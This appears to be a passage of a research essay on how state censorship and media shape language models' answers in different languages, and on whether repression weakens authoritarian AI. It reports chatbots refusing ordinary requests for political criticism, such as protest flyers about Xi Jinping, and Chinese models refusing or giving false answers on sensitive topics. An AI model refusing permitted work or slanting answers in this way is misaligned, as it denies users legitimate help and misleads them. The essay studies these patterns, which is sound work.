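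Developers' later tuning is the hardest explanation to rule out, because companies don't disclose how much of it they do in each language. If they tune a model heavily in English and lightly in Chinese, the Chinese answers will stay closer to the raw training data, and the gap between the languages will reflect both the data and the uneven tuning. Tuning can also introduce deference that didn't come from the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten commercial models to produce political criticism. The models refused 34% of the time for countries that restrict speech and 14% for freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. When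 Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the Thai king, its reasoning usually cited criminal or lèse-majesté law.

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, which suggests that the refusals depend more on developers' choices than on the web text they all use. A model that defers to Thai law might also be less critical of Thailand's rulers when answering in Thai. That would produce some of the pattern across countries without any propaganda in the training data, but it would not explain how a model learned to complete a Party slogan.

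Chatbots that search the web can pick up state media while answering, and cleaning up their training data would not prevent this. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that 16.7% of AI systems' citations went to state-controlled media when users asked in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% in English. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), written for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

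### Influence through data and control by law

OpenAI and Anthropic don't need Beijing's approval to release a model, so a pro-Beijing slant in their Chinese answers has to come from something other than Chinese regulation. In the neatest demonstration, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked models built outside China the same questions in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in Traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. The wording and grammar stayed the same, so translation couldn't account for any difference in the answers.

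Ahmed and colleagues found some sign of what they call censorship bias in every model, and answers in Traditional characters were more opinionated. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but in Traditional characters it described camps and genocide. The researchers also found pages from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains in Common Crawl. Their comparison of the two scripts, like the encyclopedia comparison, can't separate the effects of censorship from those of geography.

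Chinese developers also face direct legal control. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require their models to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a government security assessment before public release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question 100 times in most cases. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also more often completely wrong. One described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

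Censored training data could cause some of the Chinese models' refusals, since a model may know little about a dissident whose name censors have deleted. Pan and Xu reasoned that if training data alone explained the refusals, the Chinese models should refuse far less in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models aren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, although it also came from a university setting. Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that the rules caused the refusals, but compliance seems by far the most likely reason.

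Unlike Pan and Xu, Lim and Röttger found that language mattered slightly more than a model's country of origin. Pan and Xu mostly counted non-responses, which a company can impose directly, while Lim and Röttger measured the tone of essays, which is harder to control with rules and depends more on what the model has learned.

Comparing a model's answers in different languages can miss legal control altogether. DeepSeek V4 Pro looks almost balanced in *Model Audit*, where the judges preferred its Chinese answer about China only 59% of the time. But this is because its English answers are also strongly pro-China, with phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The team therefore ranked every model's answers in both languages on one scale, as *Cross-Model Audit* explains. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in either language. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were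 about 40 times the average model's.

For a Chinese model, censored training data can itself be a result of legal control, because China's rules cover training data as well as answers. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report that BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" during a 2025 enforcement campaign.

### Deliberate manipulation and openness about data

Waight and colleagues think that governments have so far influenced foreign chatbots only as a side effect of managing their own citizens. The researchers have no evidence of deliberate attempts, but they expect them. A government that wants to shape a model needs a large volume of text with consistent phrasing, ideally in a language that few outsiders write. State media already publish such text, usually for free.

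Li and colleagues looked at English-language pages in web archives from state-funded or state-run media, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. The share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect pages for datasets. State media of every kind still made up only 0.19% of the English pages, so the danger from government-controlled outlets is greater in languages with less text.

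In Good Authority, Waight and colleagues call for companies to be more open about their training data. Outside audits like theirs may not be enough, because a company could close the gap between its chatbot's Chinese and English answers by secretly translating every Chinese question into English, or by heavy tuning. The audits would then find nothing even if the state's text were still in the model. Researchers would need to search the training text itself, not just a published list of websites, because 88% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from sites that nobody would have flagged.

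## Tests of whether repression weakens a regime's own AI

A government that censors its citizens has to build its own AI from what they are still willing to write. In his solo paper, Yang argues that this makes the AI worse at censorship, extending a much older argument about what dictators can know.

### The dictator's dilemma

In late 1989, Romania's Communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, condemned unrest in Timișoara in a speech from a balcony in Bucharest. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him there in 1968, and he seems to have expected the same response. The crowd jeered instead, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

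Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, use the scene to illustrate an idea from Ronald Wintrobe's 1998 work on dictatorship. The more people fear a ruler, the less they admit to disliking him, so a powerful ruler knows little about what they think and has good reason to feel insecure.

Gehlbach and colleagues turned this into a simple model. A ruler is popular with probability *p*. If he is popular, the public always shows support. If he is unpopular, it shows support anyway with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people fake loyalty. A ruler who sees a cheering crowd can then work out how likely he is to be popular:

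probability of being popular = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose *p* is 0.4. If few people fake support and *q* is 0.2, a cheering crowd raises the probability to 0.77. If *q* is 0.9, the probability rises only to 0.43, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheering.

In the model, repression also makes it easier to send out the police. A very repressive ruler ignores the cheering, sends out the police every time and survives. The ruler most likely to fall is a moderately repressive one who gambles that the cheering is sincere. So even if repression does weaken a regime's AI, it doesn't necessarily make the regime less secure.

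### Yang's experiment

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that AI would free dictators from this problem by letting them read the public mood in huge amounts of data. To test that, Yang needed a record of what Chinese people would write if they weren't afraid, which is hard to find. As a substitute, he used about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, written at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. The writer Cory Doctorow describes the design in *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, a July 2023 post on his blog Pluralistic.

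Yang also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to judge whether posts were politically sensitive, though Farrell did not know how. Yang could use it to score every post and then simulate a more frightened public. Some simulated users censored themselves, and others engaged in preference falsification, publicly stating views that differed from their private ones. He could then compare how well AI worked at different levels of repression.

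The AI became less accurate as repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when users suddenly wrote what they thought but the AI had been trained only on posts from quieter times. Training it on more posts from the same frightened users barely helped.

Suppose, for example, that a million posts would include 50,000 angry ones if nobody were afraid, but nine in ten angry users keep quiet. The software then has 5,000 angry posts to learn from. A developer who collects ten million posts will have 50,000 angry ones, but they will still be complaints that people thought safe enough to publish. If nobody dares to call for the leader's resignation, the larger collection won't include that either.

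Deleting posts does much less damage than deterring people from writing them, because a platform can keep copies of what it deletes and train on them. In Roberts's terms, a regime that relies on fear should therefore harm its own AI more than one that relies on friction. But friction can also change what people write, since those who notice that a word gets their posts blocked may stop using it even if they aren't afraid.

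The Weibo posts are an imperfect sample of free speech because the people who wrote them had lived with censorship for years, and many had presumably learned what to avoid. If so, the experiment understates how much a real censor is missing.

A bigger worry is that "accuracy" here means agreement with a company's software, which may not match what the authorities want removed. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. The company's model in Yang's experiment also presumably learned from posts written under repression. If it can still recognise sensitive posts well enough to serve as the standard, real censors can identify them better than the simulation suggests; otherwise, the experiment measured agreement with a flawed standard. The direction of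 the result is still informative because Yang varied the repression in a controlled way, but the accuracy scores don't measure how well China's actual censors perform.

### How much foreign posts help

Yang also added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, and accounts of the result seem to conflict. Farrell reports that accuracy improved significantly. But the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Carnegie essay on coded language, writes that studies simulating this remedy found that it does not offset the bias in the domestic data.

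Doctorow's account on Pluralistic suggests that Farrell and Law are both right. The Twitter posts made the AI much better than one trained on censored posts alone, which is Farrell's comparison, but it remained far less accurate than one trained on the full, uncensored set, which is Law's. None of the three gives the accuracy figures, and neither do Yang's abstracts, so it is unclear from these accounts how much of the gap the Twitter posts closed.

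This supports only a modest version of the argument in the second half of Yang and Roberts's essay. It is still unknown whether censors train software on such posts, although Doctorow says Yang notes that dictatorships are widely thought to collect them.

Law describes a recent case that tests the crisis argument on a small scale. In September 2025 a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" spiked among Chinese users before the authorities suppressed it. WeChat, China's main messaging app, blocked one user's private joke to a colleague about immortality. Yang would predict the spike, since little in past data would lead a filter to flag the phrase as sensitive. But once officials know about a new topic, they can have it blocked without waiting for the software to learn. This is easy with one embarrassing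 phrase but much harder during a nationwide protest, when people raise many new complaints at once.

### Feedback loops and false alarms

Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace reached a similar conclusion independently of Yang in a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article. They focused less on frightened citizens than on officials, who have a reason to falsify statistics that their careers depend on. Software trained on the false figures then guides policy, and the policy produces more misleading data. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists and political opponents have more freedom to expose the errors. Farrell describes the article's arguments as plausibility claims.

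The best-documented loop of this kind comes from the United States. As Doctorow recounts, Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, the 2010 drug arrests from Oakland, California. The program directed police to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When Lum and Isaac simulated the arrests that would follow and added them to the data, the program recommended the same neighbourhood even more strongly. They could detect the error because the survey didn't depend on where police had made arrests.

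Autocrats also look for independent checks of this sort. Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read and systems for citizens' petitions. These surely help, but people who lie in public may also lie to a pollster.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian describe a different obstacle, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Suppose software scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99% of both the threats and the harmless people correctly. It catches about ten threats but also flags about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

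These false alarms occur because threats are rare, not because data are missing. Even if every citizen wrote honestly and the software learned from all of it, there would still be only ten threats in a million people. Yang's problem, by contrast, would persist in a country where half the population secretly opposed the government. Poor data do make the false alarms worse, though. If accuracy fell to 95%, the software would flag about 50,000 harmless people.

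Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. No computer can make threats more common, but at 99.99% accuracy the same scan would produce only about 100 false alarms, and a police force could easily check the 110 or so people flagged. They have a better argument for doubting that software can get anywhere near that accuracy when its targets are hiding. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, so a model trained on last month's data is always somewhat out of date.

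Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a backlash that forced a regime to retreat is the one against China's "zero-Covid" policy, which used a coloured code on people's phones to determine where they could go. During a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Nationwide protests against lockdowns followed in November, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in December.

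The Henan case is good evidence that officials corrupt their own data, because a red code there no longer indicated a risk of infection. The December reversal is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. The codes were mainly a public health tool, and the economic strain of three years of lockdowns gave Beijing other reasons to reverse the policy.

Some regimes may accept the false alarms. In a 2026 interview that Truex published in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan says that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a real threat, even to the point of mass internment. Ten thousand false alarms would do little to restrain such a government, especially if the people it wrongly detains are a small minority whom most citizens never meet.

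### Evidence that AI strengthens autocracies

The best evidence against the idea that repression severely weakens a regime's AI comes from facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest across China with local police purchasing records. (Cao, Li and Yue's paper of the same title is a separate study.) Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, and forces that had bought more of the AI later hired fewer staff.

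Whether the technology reduced unrest was harder to test, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather, which affects how likely protests are but isn't affected by police purchases. The same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where police had already built up more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other parts of local government had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result is merely due to those places being richer or more modern.

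This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, though the unrest data come from GDELT, a database built from news reports. If places that invest in surveillance also control the press more tightly, part of the measured drop in unrest might only reflect less reporting. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's political stability does not mainly depend on AI.

Their result doesn't contradict Yang's, because a facial-recognition system can learn from the faces of loyal citizens as well as dissidents, including people who have never posted a complaint. Repression can even supply useful data here. According to Beraja and colleagues, companies working for the police can gain access to government data that help them build other products. Two years after a company's first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including software for commercial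 customers. So repression may leave a regime with less useful data for its text filters but more for facial recognition, and any overall conclusion about "AI and autocracy" needs to specify the kind of AI.

Older research on surveillance suggests the same. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. Surveillance led to more targeted arrests and less spending on public goods. Xu argues that better monitoring helps a government identify its radical opponents, so it has less need to keep everyone content.

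Judging single posts may be the wrong test, even for text. Cao and colleagues conclude that the commercial system is strongest at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, rather than at copying human censors. A profile can draw on much more than one carefully worded post, so self-censorship may be less effective against it.

One reader of Farrell's post objected that China's leaders have long relied on local officials and informants, who hear what neighbours say in unguarded moments, and that this will probably go on working. That is a fair objection to the claim that bad data keep a ruler from knowing what people think, but it is less of an answer to Yang's narrower finding about censorship, because an informant's report on the mood in a village doesn't help a filter recognise a new kind of post. Human censors do help with that. According to Law, AI systems make the first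 pass and people decide the ambiguous cases. He cites leaked documents showing that Chinese companies export systems in which analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity. Human review keeps these systems working but gives up some of the savings that made AI attractive, and the reviewers are most likely to fall behind in a crisis.

Roberts's view falls between these bodies of evidence. In the interview with Truex, she says that AI can strengthen autocrats by processing information quickly and reducing their dependence on human agents, who may have their own interests. She also thinks that chatbots have made censorship easier for now, because China can block ChatGPT and control the few models that most of its citizens use. But she expects a "cat and mouse game" in which people adapt to surveillance and governments respond with more of it. She also repeats Yang's crisis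 argument, which she summarises as being less good "at doing censorship because of censorship". Her account is more even-handed than the *Journal of Democracy*'s summary of her essay with Yang.

### Whether language models remove the problem

AI has changed a lot since Yang ran his experiment. A conventional filter needs thousands of labelled posts, but a capable LLM can follow a written instruction to flag, say, complaints about police corruption with few or no labelled examples.

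Chinese censors appear to be moving in this direction. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of content and prompts that instruct AI systems. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) finds that the Communist Party uses LLMs to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. Adoption doesn't prove that the systems work well.

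Still, LLMs probably weaken Yang's result a good deal. An LLM trained on text from around the world has already learned from what exiles and foreign critics write in Chinese, so a censor who uses one gets much of the benefit of the Twitter posts without collecting any.

Censorship of the model itself might undo some of this. Roberts mentions that DeepSeek refused to answer or made mistakes when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents. But a government may not be limited by a public chatbot's refusals. Pan notes that anyone can remove some of the political constraints from Chinese models by retraining them, if their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public. She presents this as good for citizens, but a censorship office could retrain the models too.

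LLMs would still struggle with expressions that no one has written yet. During the 2022 protests, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no text for a filter to detect. Repeating Yang's experiment with a current LLM, tested on posts from a crisis that began after its training ended, would show how much of the weakness remains.
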